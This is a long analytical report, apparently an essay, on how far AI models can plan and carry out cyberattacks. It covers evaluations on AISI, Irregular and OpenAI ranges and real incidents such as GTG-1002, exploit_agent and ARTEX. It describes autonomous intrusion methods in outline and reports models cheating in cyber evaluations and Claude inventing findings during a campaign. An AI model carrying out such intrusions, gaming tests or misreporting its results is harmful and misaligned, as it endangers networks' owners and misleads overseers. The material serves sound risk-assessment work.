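Here a and k are constants that differ between models. For Opus 4.6, k is about 6. If the relationship continued, the model would need several hundred times its 100-million-token budget to average all 32 steps. A 100-million-token run cost about $85, according to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, so the larger run would cost tens of thousands of dollars. Nobody has tested the relationship that far, and the longer steps at the end of the route are a reason to doubt that it would hold. Mythos Preview, a better model, sometimes finished the attack with 100 million tokens.

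Extra tokens do not help every model equally. AISI's *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* measured how quickly each model was still improving near the token limit. It counted a model as levelling off if, at that rate, a tenfold larger budget would add less than one percentage point to its score, or about a third of a step. By this standard, three of the five models it tested on The Last Ones were still improving.

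Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview had levelled off. Sonnet 4.5 seemed to have reached the limit of its ability at a low score. The newer Mythos Preview checkpoint probably levelled off because its score was already high and it had less left to gain, although it still did not finish every time. The earlier checkpoint was still improving at 100 million tokens.

### Where the attacks stall

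Older and weaker models usually stop early in The Last Ones. GPT-4o's progress flattens out near the start, according to The Decoder's description of AISI's chart. GLM-5.2, a downloadable model released in June 2026, kept pace with Opus 4.6 as far as step 11 and then stalled. On Cooling Tower, the April version of Mythos Preview got stuck in the ordinary IT systems, so its failure is weak evidence about whether it could attack industrial equipment.

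A model may stall because it lacks the skill for a particular step, has lost track of what it found earlier, or is exploring a part of the network that leads nowhere. AISI cautions that progress charts alone cannot show whether a model lacked cyber skill or the ability to keep planning and acting over a long attack. Other details of the results make some explanations more likely than others.

Sonnet 4.5 may have gained little from more tokens because it lacked the skill to perform a necessary step. Mythos Preview probably didn't fail on The Last Ones for lack of skill, since it finished the same attack three times in April and so could carry out every necessary step, though not reliably.

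Its ten attempts averaged 22 steps, or 220 in total. The three finished attempts account for 96 of those, so the seven failed ones averaged about 18, not much more than the average for Opus 4.6. Later models seem to have got further even when they failed. If CAISI's average of 28.5 steps is for the two models that finished six and seven times, their failed attempts averaged about 22 steps.

The April result, including the averages, is consistent with two very different patterns. Mythos Preview may have a small chance of failing at every step, or nearly every step may be easy while one in the middle stops most attempts. In the first case, small improvements throughout the attack would double the success rate. If the steps are independent, a 96.3% success rate per step gives a 30% chance of completing all 32, and 98.4% gives a 60% chance. In the second case, the model could double its success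 rate by improving only at the difficult step.

Lost information could also cause a stall. AISI's harness shortens a long record by replacing its earlier parts with a summary the model writes. If the summary omits a password, the model may fail much later at an otherwise easy step. Happe and Cito saw a similar failure when their planner left a captured password out of its instructions to the executor. AISI's step counts cannot show how often lost information caused stalls in its ranges.

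A poor choice of route is harder to recognise, because a model that uses its budget on the wrong machines may still carry out each action correctly. *AgentCyberRange* (2026), a study by the Nuwa Frontier AI Safety Lab on a different set of simulated networks, found that leading systems missed hidden ways in and struggled with long chains of steps after entry. Their results also varied widely between runs, which suggests that early choices or chance errors matter too, since a lack of skill should affect every run in much the same way.

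Researchers could separate the three causes by restarting a stalled attack at the same point with a complete and correct record. If the model then continued, it had probably lost information. If it continued only after they told it which machine to try next, the problem was its choice of route. If it failed even with that help, it probably lacked the skill for the step.

Some recent models can recover from a mistake. Help Net Security's *Frontier AI cleared every OT attack goal Booz Allen set* (2026) describes an October test by the American consulting company Booz Allen in a laboratory that imitated a factory. The models received only the boundaries of the network's sections, and they achieved all eight objectives. In one case, a model altered the wrong version of an operator's display and saw that the screens had not changed. It then found the version in use and altered that instead.

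This is a clear case of models noticing a failure and replanning, in an environment similar to Cooling Tower. But the models needed a person's approval before causing any physical effect, and the account omits which models were used and how many attempts they needed. They may have failed many times before reaching all eight objectives.

### CyScenarioBench

Irregular designed CyScenarioBench to test whether a model can plan a long attack, adapt to what it finds and recover from errors. To make a scenario, Irregular identifies the decisions that attackers faced in a real incident. It turns these into an attack tree, a diagram of the possible routes and what each step requires. It then builds a new network to match the tree and keeps the network private so that models cannot have been trained on it.

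The benchmark's highest level simulates a full campaign with several possible routes, so the model has to choose between them, which a single planted chain may not require. Some scenarios also include simulated employees, some more cautious than others, so the model has to adapt to each person's replies.

Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had an average success rate of 59%, up from 27% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra succeeded at least once in nine of the ten scenarios, including one that no OpenAI model had solved before. If the 59% average weights all ten scenarios equally, Astra's average on those nine was about 66%, so it still failed about a third of its attempts at attacks it was able to complete.

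Irregular also tested both models on separate, well-defined tasks.

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| CyScenarioBench | 27% | 59% |
| Separate tasks: attacking a simulated network | 94% | 100% |
| Separate tasks: finding and using software weaknesses | 85% | 100% |
| Separate tasks: avoiding detection | 51% | 52% |

GPT-5.6 Sol could do most of the network tasks separately but failed nearly three quarters of its attempts at complete scenarios. This supports Irregular's view that putting steps together is a different problem from performing them. Astra's score on complete scenarios rose much more than its scores on separate tasks, which might mean that its main advance was in planning.

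A simpler possible explanation is that Astra made fewer mistakes at each step, without choosing better routes. Because errors compound, this could have doubled its score. In an attack with 21 necessary and independent steps, raising the success rate per step from 94% to 97.5% raises the chance of finishing from 27% to 59%. Irregular's scenarios do not all have 21 steps, and their steps are unlikely to be independent, but the example shows that a small gain in reliability could explain a large gain in score.

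Counts of each type of failure would help settle this. Irregular's benchmark records when a model loses track of what it is doing, picks the wrong branch, follows a plan to a dead end or cannot fix a problem, but Irregular has published success rates for these two models without these counts. It also says its measures of accumulated errors and of how well a model tracks the situation are still coarse.

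### What a planted route leaves untested

On a range with a planted route, it always makes sense to keep looking. A real network may have no weakness the attacker can use, or none worth the time, so a good planner has to recognise when to stop. Models have done poorly at this in puzzles with impossible goals. AISI's two ranges can't show whether models have the same problem in cyberattacks, because both ranges can be solved.

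The builders of a range also do some of the planning in advance by arranging the weaknesses so that each one gives the attacker something useful for the next step. The model still has to find that sequence, but it is certain to exist. The useful steps are also easier to find among 20 machines than in a large company, where most machines don't help the attacker get any further.

The step count measures progress along the route the simulation's builders planned, but no one has marked out such a route in an ordinary company's network. A model that makes progress on a different route may get no credit until it reaches one of the expected steps.

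A planted route also requires little ability to invent a method, since the builders chose weaknesses they already knew how to use. AISI concluded from Mythos Preview's April result that the model could attack at least small, weakly defended and vulnerable company networks once it had access. CAISI lists the "intentional attack path" and the absence of defenders among the differences between The Last Ones and real networks.

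Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reported that AISI's newer range, Zero Energy, has stronger security and no planted route. On Zero Energy, models formed hypotheses, designed experiments to test them and built their own tools. AISI had not seen this behaviour in any earlier range, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). Irregular's FrontierCyber also has no planted weaknesses and tests models on real products.

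## Can models find a route that nobody built in?

By December 2026, two OpenAI models had taken over a simulated company network into which AISI had deliberately built no attack route. They succeeded in all 23 runs they completed. This is a harder planning task than The Last Ones, because the attacker has to find out whether a route exists before following one.

### When there may be nothing to find

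When nobody has planted a route, each failure to find one is a sign that there may be none. Suppose q is the probability, before the attack, that a route exists, and d is the probability that a search of a certain length would find it if it did. If the search finds nothing, the probability that a route exists becomes:

P(route exists | nothing found) = q(1 − d) / (1 − qd)

If there is a 50% chance that a route exists and a search would find an existing route 80% of the time, a failed search lowers the chance that one exists to about 17%, and a sensible attacker might move on. When a route has been planted, that chance is 100% and stays there however long the search has failed.

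A planning program can rule out every possible sequence of moves in a fully described puzzle, which proves that the puzzle has no solution. An intruder can't prove that a network has no attack route, because its description of the network is incomplete and may omit weaknesses that nobody has discovered. It can only judge whether more searching is worth the time.

The formula also helps interpret a failed attack. If a weak model has only a 10% chance of finding an existing route, its failure lowers the probability that one exists from 50% to about 47%. A network that has withstood a weak model may therefore be no safer than previously thought.

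### The Zero Energy range

Zero Energy imitates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research, and AISI took five months to design, build and secure it, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack ‘hardest’ British cybersecurity test*.

SpecterOps, an American security company, assisted AISI, and the NCSC helped review the security architecture. The NCSC found no complete route to the goal, according to Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido*, which bases this on a summary by another outlet, Madrobot.

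Help Net Security gives the fullest description of the network, which has three separate systems of accounts and permissions, for corporate, management and research computers. Administrators do sensitive work from a dedicated machine, computers sign or encrypt the traffic between them, and protection software runs automatically.

Each model started with a connection to the network and a computer with standard attack tools, but no login details. Its goal was to gain administrative control of the Windows systems in the research domain, and it had to prove this by supplying the password hash of the main administrator account. A password hash is a scrambled form of a password that an attacker can sometimes use to log in. AISI gave the models this objective but no hints about how to reach it.

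### The results

AISI published the results on 1 December in AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range* (2026).

| Model | Completed runs that succeeded | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

An infrastructure problem cut short a twelfth run of GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on The Last Ones used 73.1 million tokens, below AISI's limit of 100 million. The five-hour break-in reported in headlines was its fastest run, which took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. A typical run took almost three times as long.

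AISI's own forecast is better evidence that the result was unexpected than the five months spent building the network, because build time is a poor measure of how hard a network is to attack. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve the range. AISI had also raised its forecasts of cyber capability throughout the year, and progress still exceeded them, according to CursDeGuvernare's *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy”, cel mai dificil test*.

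GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all twelve of its runs on Zero Energy, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 74% to 100% for its true success rate on that network. The runs show that the model can get through Zero Energy reliably, but they don't show how many other well-protected networks it could get through.

The Astra results also show that a route existed, so GPT-5.6 Sol must have failed either to find it or to follow it. Because there was a route, Zero Energy cannot show whether Astra would recognise a network without one and stop.

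### Adding a method to the list

In classical planning, the list of possible actions is fixed before the search begins. An attacker that has tried every method it knows without success needs a new action. AISI describes how the Astra models found new ones by forming hypotheses, running experiments and building their own tools.

The model guesses how a protected service behaves in some unusual situation. It then chooses an action that tests the guess, and keeps or drops the guess based on the result. The action may not bring the model any closer to the administrator's account, so an agent that took whatever looked best at each step might never try it.

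The models also combined what they had learned from different systems. When they lacked a working tool for the next step, they wrote one or repaired one that had failed. Their work drew on network protocol analysis, operating system internals, and cryptography. This is the fifth demand on an attacker's planning, which is to devise a method where no known one works. A model can meet it even if a human researcher has already thought of the same method.

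The Straits Times quotes AISI as saying that the models "may possess greater autonomous problem-solving capabilities" than earlier ones. AISI's earlier ranges had planted weaknesses, so models may have had little reason to experiment. That can't explain why Sol failed on Zero Energy, but Sol may also have formed hypotheses and lacked the technical skill to test them. Comparing the records of its runs with Astra's would show whether the new ability lay in planning the research or in carrying it out.

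### The flaws in the test

AISI concludes that the two models can take over a simulated company network without human help when the network is hardened and has no known attack path. A hardened network is one whose owner has closed unnecessary ways in and added protection. Zero Energy had five flaws that affect this conclusion. Three could overturn part of it, and two only limit where it applies.

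AISI intended the models to break into the outward-facing machines first and continue from there. A router misconfiguration let them reach protected internal systems directly from their own computer. They still had no login details, but AISI said they began from "a position of assumed compromise" (quoted in Mathur, *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*).

Because of this, no one can claim that the models broke into the network from outside, but the finding that they went from having no account to controlling the research domain still holds. The times and costs are probably lower than they would have been on the network AISI intended, because the models could skip part of the attack.

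The error also weakens the NCSC's review as evidence that the finished network had no easy route, because the NCSC reviewed the architecture, and a sound design can still have one device set up wrongly. AISI's own checks also missed the mistake, according to Diario TI. Real networks contain such mistakes, so using one is part of an intruder's skill, but this one makes it harder to tell how much the stronger protections slowed the models down.

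AISI had turned off a group of Windows protections that did not work well in the range's virtual machines. One of them, Credential Guard, isolates login details so that an intruder who controls a machine cannot easily read them. Turning it off could seriously weaken the claim that the network was hardened, because intruders often move between machines using stolen login details. If every successful run depended on details that Credential Guard would have protected, readers could learn little from the result about networks that use it. If the models got through in some other way, turning it on would make no difference. AISI could find out by repeating the test with Credential Guard on, using equipment that supports it.

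The test systems had only the security updates issued before September 2026. AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November, so the software was more than two months out of date. If all the runs relied on a weakness that a later update fixed, a fully updated network would have stopped them, but the result would still apply to organisations that take months to install updates. The models had no internet access during the test and could not look up what the newer updates had fixed, so they would have had to know about the weakness from training or find it themselves.

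The models had the narrow goal of obtaining a password hash, which is either right or wrong. They did not have to decide which of the company's files were valuable, find them, copy them out or remove the evidence, so the result covers only the middle of an intrusion. This limitation is modest, though, because an attacker with administrative control of the research domain can reach most of what is stored there.

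Zero Energy is much smaller than most companies' networks and runs entirely on the company's own machines. Most organisations now use cloud services to manage logins and security, so the models' success may not transfer to them. The network's small size probably also made the search easier. But it had no real users who might make mistakes and no forgotten old systems, both of which give attackers extra ways in. Infosecurity Magazine notes that AISI's network may be more secure than many real ones. These differences limit the result, but it is unclear whether they make it too optimistic or too pessimistic.

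The flaws do not explain the difference between the models if AISI ran Sol on the same version of the range. Sol would then have had the same accidental access and faced the same weakened protection, yet it never succeeded. So the evidence that the Astra models are much better than Sol at this kind of attack is stronger than the evidence that they could take over a properly configured network.

Cheating could have undermined the result more than any of the five flaws, and AISI had already found models cheating in its other cyber evaluations. According to CursDeGuvernare, AISI kept the range offline and used separate monitoring to keep the models within the test's limits. These precautions make cheating a less likely explanation for 23 successes, although monitoring can miss it.

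### What the floor applies to

AISI says its findings are "a floor, not a ceiling" for the two models' abilities. It thinks the models' unfamiliar behaviour suggests they can do more than it observed. It adds that a better harness, a larger budget or a person directing the agent could improve the results. All of this is plausible, and a perfect score cannot show the limit of a model's ability.

But the floor applies only to the network the models attacked. Their success rate might be lower with the router configured correctly and Credential Guard turned on, and additional perfect runs on the easier version would not rule that out.

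AISI plans to strengthen the isolation between parts of the network and to test models starting from both outside and inside. If the models succeed from the inside but fail from the outside, the hard part is gaining initial access. AISI also plans to test models from other companies, since all three in this study came from OpenAI.

### FrontierCyber and real products

A perfect score on one network doesn't show how often a model would find a way into a different target. Irregular's FrontierCyber provides better evidence, with 226 challenges built around current commercial software and hardware. Each challenge gives the model a security objective that Irregular can verify it has met, but Irregular doesn't plant a route to that objective. Some challenges may require a zero-day, a weakness the product's maker doesn't yet know about. In others, the model may be able to use a known weakness in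 a realistic setup.

GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of the challenges, or 38%. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34, or 15%.

| Predicted difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

Astra solved at least 52 of the challenges that Sol failed, so those challenges were possible. The other failures are ambiguous, because a product may have no weakness that would achieve the objective. Astra's 38% is therefore not directly comparable with its 59% on CyScenarioBench, where the scenarios come with attack routes.

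Irregular's difficulty levels are evidently only a rough guide to how hard the challenges are for models. Sol did slightly better on Hard challenges than on Easy ones, and Astra did better on Hard than on Medium. The score of zero on Elite challenges may also come from a small sample. If the percentages are shares of challenges solved, Sol's 34 successes imply that at most about 30 of the 226 challenges were Elite.

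Astra found several zero-days during the test. One, in a widely used database system, let it run commands with the database server's permissions. Another let an app on an up-to-date mobile device change or delete text messages it was only allowed to read. The model tried this second method on data it had created before using it on the target message. This is a small example of the planning AISI observed, because the model tested an uncertain step where failure would do no harm.

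FrontierCyber's challenges centre on particular products, whereas Zero Energy requires a model to get through a whole network. Astra's ability to find a new weakness in a database does not show that it could reach that database inside a company, or move from there to other systems. But the two tests together make it unlikely that Astra's success on Zero Energy came only from some peculiarity of AISI's range.

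Irregular concluded that Astra could pose a meaningful risk to real systems, but that its abilities "did not extend to successful attacks against fully hardened targets". In one of Irregular's examples, Astra found a flaw in a common browser that let it run its own code, but Irregular had disabled the browser's sandbox, the barrier between a web page and the rest of the computer. An attack on an ordinary browser would have needed a second flaw to get past the sandbox.

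### OpenAI's Critical threshold

OpenAI decides which safeguards a model needs under its Preparedness Framework. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says a model reaches the Critical threshold for cybersecurity if it meets either of two conditions:

- It can find zero-days "of all severity levels" and develop working attacks on them in many hardened, real-world critical systems, without human intervention.
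- It can devise and carry out new strategies for complete cyberattacks on hardened targets when someone gives it only a high-level goal.

On 1 September 2026 OpenAI announced that GPT-6 Astra met the threshold, the first model it had placed at this level. Part of OpenAI's evidence was a perfect score on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known weaknesses into working attacks. OpenAI was concerned that the test material might have been in Astra's training data, so it built a second test from 20 serious, more recently disclosed weaknesses in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. Astra succeeded far more often than Sol and used far fewer tokens. It also discovered two zero-days and used them in an attack.

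OpenAI's experts then assessed Astra on a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. Astra escaped the browser's sandbox and ran commands on the host computer, which went further than the browser attack in Irregular's test. On the operating system, it combined several weaknesses to get from an ordinary user account to full control.

This evidence mostly bears on the first condition. It is strong on the quality of Astra's attacks but weaker on how many kinds of system Astra can attack. The condition requires success in "many" critical systems, but *Path to Astra* describes new attack chains against only one browser and one operating system in the expert assessments. The condition also excludes human intervention, and *Path to Astra* doesn't specify how much the experts directed the model.

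*Path to Astra* gives no example of the complete network attack that the second condition requires. Zero Energy came closer three months later. AISI's researchers said their findings supported the conclusion that both Astra models met OpenAI's threshold, according to Anews' *OpenAIs GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UKs toughest cyber test in just 5 hours* (2026). The models had only a goal and devised their own strategy. But the router error let them skip the outer machines, so the attack was not end to end. The missing security feature also makes it debatable whether the target was fully hardened.

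Irregular's finding is hard to reconcile with a broad reading of either condition. Irregular does not comment on OpenAI's designation in its assessment. Part of the conflict may come from the word "hardened", which can describe anything from a well-maintained browser to a system with every available protection turned on. Astra has beaten some targets that OpenAI and AISI call hardened, but failed against those that Irregular calls fully hardened. The case for the Critical designation is therefore reasonable if the threshold covers the targets Astra has beaten, but much weaker if it requires success against fully hardened ones.

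## How much did AI decide in the attacks seen so far?

In the real attacks that investigators have described since 2025, people usually chose the target, and AI models did a growing share of the work after that. That share is harder to measure than in a cyber range, where testers can record every action. Investigators of a real attack may have only a piece of malware, a server the attacker left exposed, or a company's records of how someone used its model. They can rarely answer all four questions about autonomy: who chose the target, who chose the route, who carried out the steps and who checked the results.

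### LameHug and models inside malware

In July 2025, Ukraine's national computer emergency team reported malware called LameHug. It is linked to APT28, a Russian hacking group, which spread it by email from a compromised account. Once on a victim's computer, LameHug contacted Hugging Face, an online service that hosts AI models. It sent written descriptions of tasks to Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba. The model turned each description into commands, and the malware ran them.

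Gianpaolo Russo, an engineer at MITRE, explained in Infosecurity Magazine's *MITRE* that LameHug gave the attacker an advantage because the model wrote the harmful code later, so a scan of the program would not find it. But he saw no "intelligent control" in LameHug. Its operators had scripted all the control in advance and left only low-level work to the model. He called the operation fairly primitive, and his own team had already built a nearly identical prototype.

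In LameHug, people chose the tasks in advance and the model wrote the commands, whereas in Incalmo the model chose the next task and ordinary software wrote the commands. If LameHug's attackers had written the commands themselves, the attack would have followed the same steps but been easier to detect.

In later malware, the model decided slightly more. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (May 2026) describes PROMPTSPY, a program that spies on Android phones. PROMPTSPY sends a description of what is on the screen to Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small Google model, which returns the next tap or swipe. The model therefore reacts to conditions on the infected device, which LameHug's model did not. However, another part of the malware sets the goal, and the known use of this feature is limited to keeping PROMPTSPY running on the phone.

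### GTG-1002 and the 80–90% figure

GTG-1002 is the first case in which a model reportedly did most of the work of an espionage campaign. Anthropic disclosed it in November 2025 and attributed it to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group used Claude Code against roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical companies and government agencies, and broke into several, according to Newsmax's *Foreign Spies Deploying AI in Cyberattacks* (2025).

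In its report on the campaign, Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80–90% of the tactical work. People chose the targets and stepped in at perhaps four to six important points in each intrusion. They approved the move from surveying a network to attacking it, allowed Claude to use stolen login details to go further, and decided which data to take. Claude planned and carried out most of the steps in between.

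Claude also often overstated what it had found and sometimes made things up, for example by claiming to have login details that did not work or by presenting public information as an important discovery. GTG-1002's human operators therefore had to check its claims, and Anthropic described this as an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

Some security researchers doubted the account. Dan Tentler, founder of the security company Phobos Group, found it hard to believe that attackers could get so much more out of these models than everyone else. Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, objected that the attackers had not invented anything new and that existing defences would probably detect the public tools they used. He also criticised Anthropic for not publishing the technical traces that other organisations would need to look for the same intruders.

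Tentler's objection is somewhat weaker now, because Claude Sonnet 4.5 has since succeeded on the Equifax replica without a special harness. That result makes the account of GTG-1002 more plausible, although it doesn't show what happened in that campaign. Beaumont is right that the tools were old, but that doesn't show who did the planning, because an agent can choose its own route through a network using tools somebody else wrote. His complaint about the missing traces is stronger. Only Anthropic could see what the attackers had asked Claude to do, so nobody outside the company could check the 80–90% figure. Anthropic's later study of 832 banned accounts added detail about the campaign's techniques, but it also used the company's own records.

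Even if the figure is accurate, the model's share of the work is a poor measure of who was in control. Suppose a model takes 995 actions during an intrusion and a person makes five decisions. The model has done 99.5% of the work by that count, but the person could have stopped or redirected the attack at any of those five points. However, a person who approves whatever the model proposes adds very little. To tell these cases apart, we would need to know how often the operators of GTG-1002 rejected or changed the model's proposals.

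Newsmax began its article by announcing an era of "fully autonomous, AI-driven cyberattacks", but then reported that the AI had automated 80–90% of the operation. Humans did the rest, including choosing the victims and deciding to take their data.

### What Google saw in early 2026

In February 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group reported that attackers were getting more done by using AI to survey targets, deceive people and develop malware. By May, it was reporting AI agents that took part in the attacks themselves.

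In one case, a suspected Chinese group used two agentic offensive frameworks, HexStrike and Strix, which connect language models to attack tools, against a Japanese technology company and an East Asian cybersecurity platform. HexStrike kept a lasting record of what it had learned about the target and switched between tools based on its own reasoning. Strix looked for weaknesses and checked whether they were real. The agents therefore chose some of the steps and checked some of the results, but Google Threat Intelligence Group describes only the search for weaknesses, the survey stage of an intrusion.

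The May report also describes the first zero-day exploit that Google believes was developed with AI. Criminals had found a flaw in a widely used administration tool that let them skip the second step of a two-step login if they already had a valid password. They planned to use the exploit against many victims at once, but Google discovered it beforehand and may have prevented the attack.

Google inferred the model's involvement from the style of the attack program, which had textbook formatting, long explanatory notes and an invented severity score. That style is good evidence that a model wrote the program but weaker evidence that it found the flaw, since a person could have found the flaw and asked for the code. Google is highly confident that a model helped with both, but finding the flaw and writing the program would still be a single difficult step in an attack that people had planned.

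### A credential theft in under six hours

A case from the second quarter of 2026 went further, because agents ran a whole operation with little supervision. Mandiant, Google's incident-response company, traced it to an attacker who was probably after money. According to SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* (2026), the attacker broke into an organisation's cloud systems before putting the agents together. The agents consisted of an AI coding chatbot, a prompt and a set of written instructions.

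From there, the agents searched other organisations' systems for weaknesses and collected login credentials. Help Net Security's *Threat actors are giving AI agents a bigger role in cyberattacks* (2026) reports that the attacker planned, built and ran this campaign in less than six hours and obtained thousands of credentials. Without human help, the agents managed the scanning, dealt with errors and kept changing the internet addresses the traffic came from.

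The agents noticed and fixed technical failures, which met part of the fourth demand on an attacker's planning. But they had playbooks, written instructions that set out the operation beforehand. CyberInsider reports that Google considers the campaign significant for its speed and independence, but does not consider the attacker's techniques new.

Mass theft also needs less planning than an attack on a particular organisation, because the agent can abandon any target that causes trouble and rarely has to work out another approach. Suppose it follows the same five steps against each target and has a 50% chance of completing each step. It would complete all five about 3% of the time, so it would usually fail against a single company but succeed about 3,100 times against 100,000 targets. Nobody has published the real success rate in this campaign, but it needn't have been high to produce thousands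 of stolen credentials.

In the same report, Google said it had not yet seen attackers use "fully autonomous pipelines" against real targets. CyberInsider's summary limits this to systems that discover and exploit zero-days from end to end. Google had also watched a Chinese espionage group try to build an agent that would observe a target, reason about it and act, but the group got no further than attempts.

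### exploit_agent and the rest of the intrusion

Two months later, Google reported a case that had no person in one important stage. On 16 November 2026 it described exploit_agent, a system of several AI models that its researchers had found on a server the attacker left open to the internet. NDTV's *Google Warns 'Era Of Autonomous AI Attacks Has Arrived'* explains how it worked:

1. A software company releases a patch, an update that fixes a weakness in a web application.
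2. The system compares the code before and after the patch to work out what the weakness was.
3. It writes an exploit, a program that uses the weakness.
4. It runs the exploit automatically, which can work on any site that has not installed the patch yet.

Google said this was the first time it had seen attackers automate both finding and exploiting weaknesses "without a human in the loop". The task required planning, because the models had to guess what the patch had fixed and then test that guess. Cybersecurity360's *Google scopre exploit_agent* points out that such an agent can read a website's error messages and adjust its next attempt much faster than a person could. The task is still easier than finding a zero-day, because the patch shows roughly where to look.

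Google's report separates the autonomous stages the company saw from attacks that are autonomous throughout, according to Coin Insider's *Google Warns of Increasingly Autonomous AI-Powered Cyberattacks*. Many people still took the report to mean that AI had carried out an entire attack. The headline of Realitatea's *Google*, a Romanian news article, called it the first completely automated cyberattack. ETV Bharat's *Google Finds Hackers Using AI Agents To Launch Attacks* (2026) had "With No Human Involvement" in its full headline, although the article refers to "whole stages" of attacks. Google partly encouraged this reading by saying that the era of autonomous attacks had arrived.

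Of the six stages of an intrusion, exploit_agent covers delivery and breach. The server also held scripts for the next stage, including some to explore a victim's internal network, guess passwords and install hidden ways back in. Google described these as capable of supporting later activity, which leaves unclear whether a model or a person ran them. Somebody also had to decide which applications the system would watch. The records on the server suggest that the operator was interested in French media, entertainment and education websites, so a person may also have chosen the victims.

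It is also uncertain how well exploit_agent worked. The server held data stolen from victims, but NDTV notes that Google did not establish that one of the system's own exploits was used to steal it, or say how many organisations were affected. The operator could have stolen the data with ordinary tools kept on the same server. A note in the settings called the system a "pilot", so it may still have been being tested.

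Running an exploit automatically also doesn't mean that it works. Help Net Security's *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* reports that hundreds of exploits that did not work appeared online after two patches came out on 21 October. Google blamed language models for a flood of such programs. An automated system can repeat the same mistake many times without anyone noticing, unless it can reliably check whether it got in.

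For some victims, though, the missing stages may not matter much. If a small website keeps its customer records on the same server as its pages, an attacker who breaks into the server has almost finished. A large company keeps its records deeper in its network, where the attacker still has to find and reach them. exploit_agent is therefore stronger evidence about attacks on simple websites than about the multi-stage intrusions that AISI simulates.

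### Agents designed to run alone

In summer 2026, researchers at the security company Symantec captured the instructions of an AI agent designed to carry out attacks without human help. The instructions are the most complete design for such an attack, but nobody has seen the agent carry one out. The researchers used a honeypot, a decoy that attracts attackers so researchers can study them, which imitated an AI model left unprotected on the internet. The attackers' software was looking for such models so that somebody else would pay for the computing, and it sent the honeypot its full instructions.

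Infosecurity Magazine describes those instructions, which Symantec published on 21 October. They gave the agent about 74 tools and allowed it up to 100,000 actions without human approval. It was told to look for targets, exploit weaknesses, steal login details and databases, install programs that generate cryptocurrency for the attacker, and reinfect machines their owners had cleaned. Symantec said an operator could "hand the model a goal and let it work".

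But the honeypot never ran any of the attackers' tools, so Symantec saw what the agent was supposed to do but not whether it succeeded. The limit of 100,000 actions is only a setting, and does not show that the agent could keep a coherent plan going for that long.

Unit 42, the research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, has described a Chinese-speaking attacker who used Telegram, a messaging service, to give orders to an agent running on a DeepSeek model. According to Unit 42, the agent found targets and their weaknesses, obtained attack tools and started attacks on its own. It is one of the few real cases in which a model seems to have chosen the victims. However, the confirmed damage came from attacks that the person carried out by hand, and Unit 42's evidence doesn't show that the agent could finish an attack.

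The only claim of a complete intrusion by agents concerns a government network in Taiwan. Security Arsenal, a security company's blog, says that eight coordinated agents broke in, took over accounts and stole data over about four days in July 2025, with minimal human oversight. It attributes the claim to the Israeli company Dream. The claim would be important if it were true, but the blog partly infers how the attack went from how such systems are usually built, so it is weak evidence of what the agents decided. "Minimal" oversight could also mean anything from a single instruction to approval at every stage, as in GTG-1002.

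### ARTEX, CAIRN and similar frameworks

Since August 2026, attackers have not had to build such a system themselves. ARTEX is an agentic offensive framework that a developer called "Autumn-27" published in July 2026 for authorised penetration testing. It has no model of its own and connects to models from companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepSeek. The user gives it an objective in plain language, and its agents turn the objective into commands and run them.

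The FBI warned about ARTEX on 13 November. Infosecurity Magazine's *FBI Highlights Growing Abuse of AI-Driven Pentesting Framework ARTEX* reports that some intrusions went from initial targeting to privileged access (administrator-level or close to it) in under three hours. The developer withdrew ARTEX in October, but copies and a paid version still circulate.

The FBI also found that attackers mostly connected ARTEX to Chinese models, especially DeepSeek's Flash family, because these models are capable and cheap and do not seem to refuse requests presented as penetration testing. They are not the strongest models available, so attackers' success with them supports the point from the Incalmo tests that a good harness can make up for a weaker model, at least on easy targets.

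Several cases show what attackers achieved with ARTEX, although the published figures do not always agree:

- South Korean banks: an attacker combined ARTEX with Claude Code agents, and personal data of about 67,000 people leaked.
- Customers of ConnectWise, a company that provides backup software: attackers tried to get into more than 2,250 customer environments. Some reports of the FBI warning say they gained access to all of them, but NDTV Profit's *AI-Powered Hacking Threat* calls these attempted sign-ins. The security company Huntress counted at least 162 that were actually compromised, according to iAfrica's *FBI Warns AI Hacking Tool ARTEX Is Powering Fast, Automated Cyberattacks Worldwide*.
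- Vapor Panda, a Chinese espionage group: it attacked more than 200 organisations in 14 countries. iAfrica reports at least nine compromised, while The Vanguard USA's *FBI Warns ARTEX AI Agents Automate Cyberattacks* gives about 140 breached targets in 11 days.

The two figures for Vapor Panda may count different things, such as organisations and individual systems. Using the lower figures, the attackers got into about 7% of the ConnectWise customers they tried and about 4% of Vapor Panda's targets. These rates would be poor for a penetration tester hired to get into one company, but good enough for an attacker who can try hundreds.

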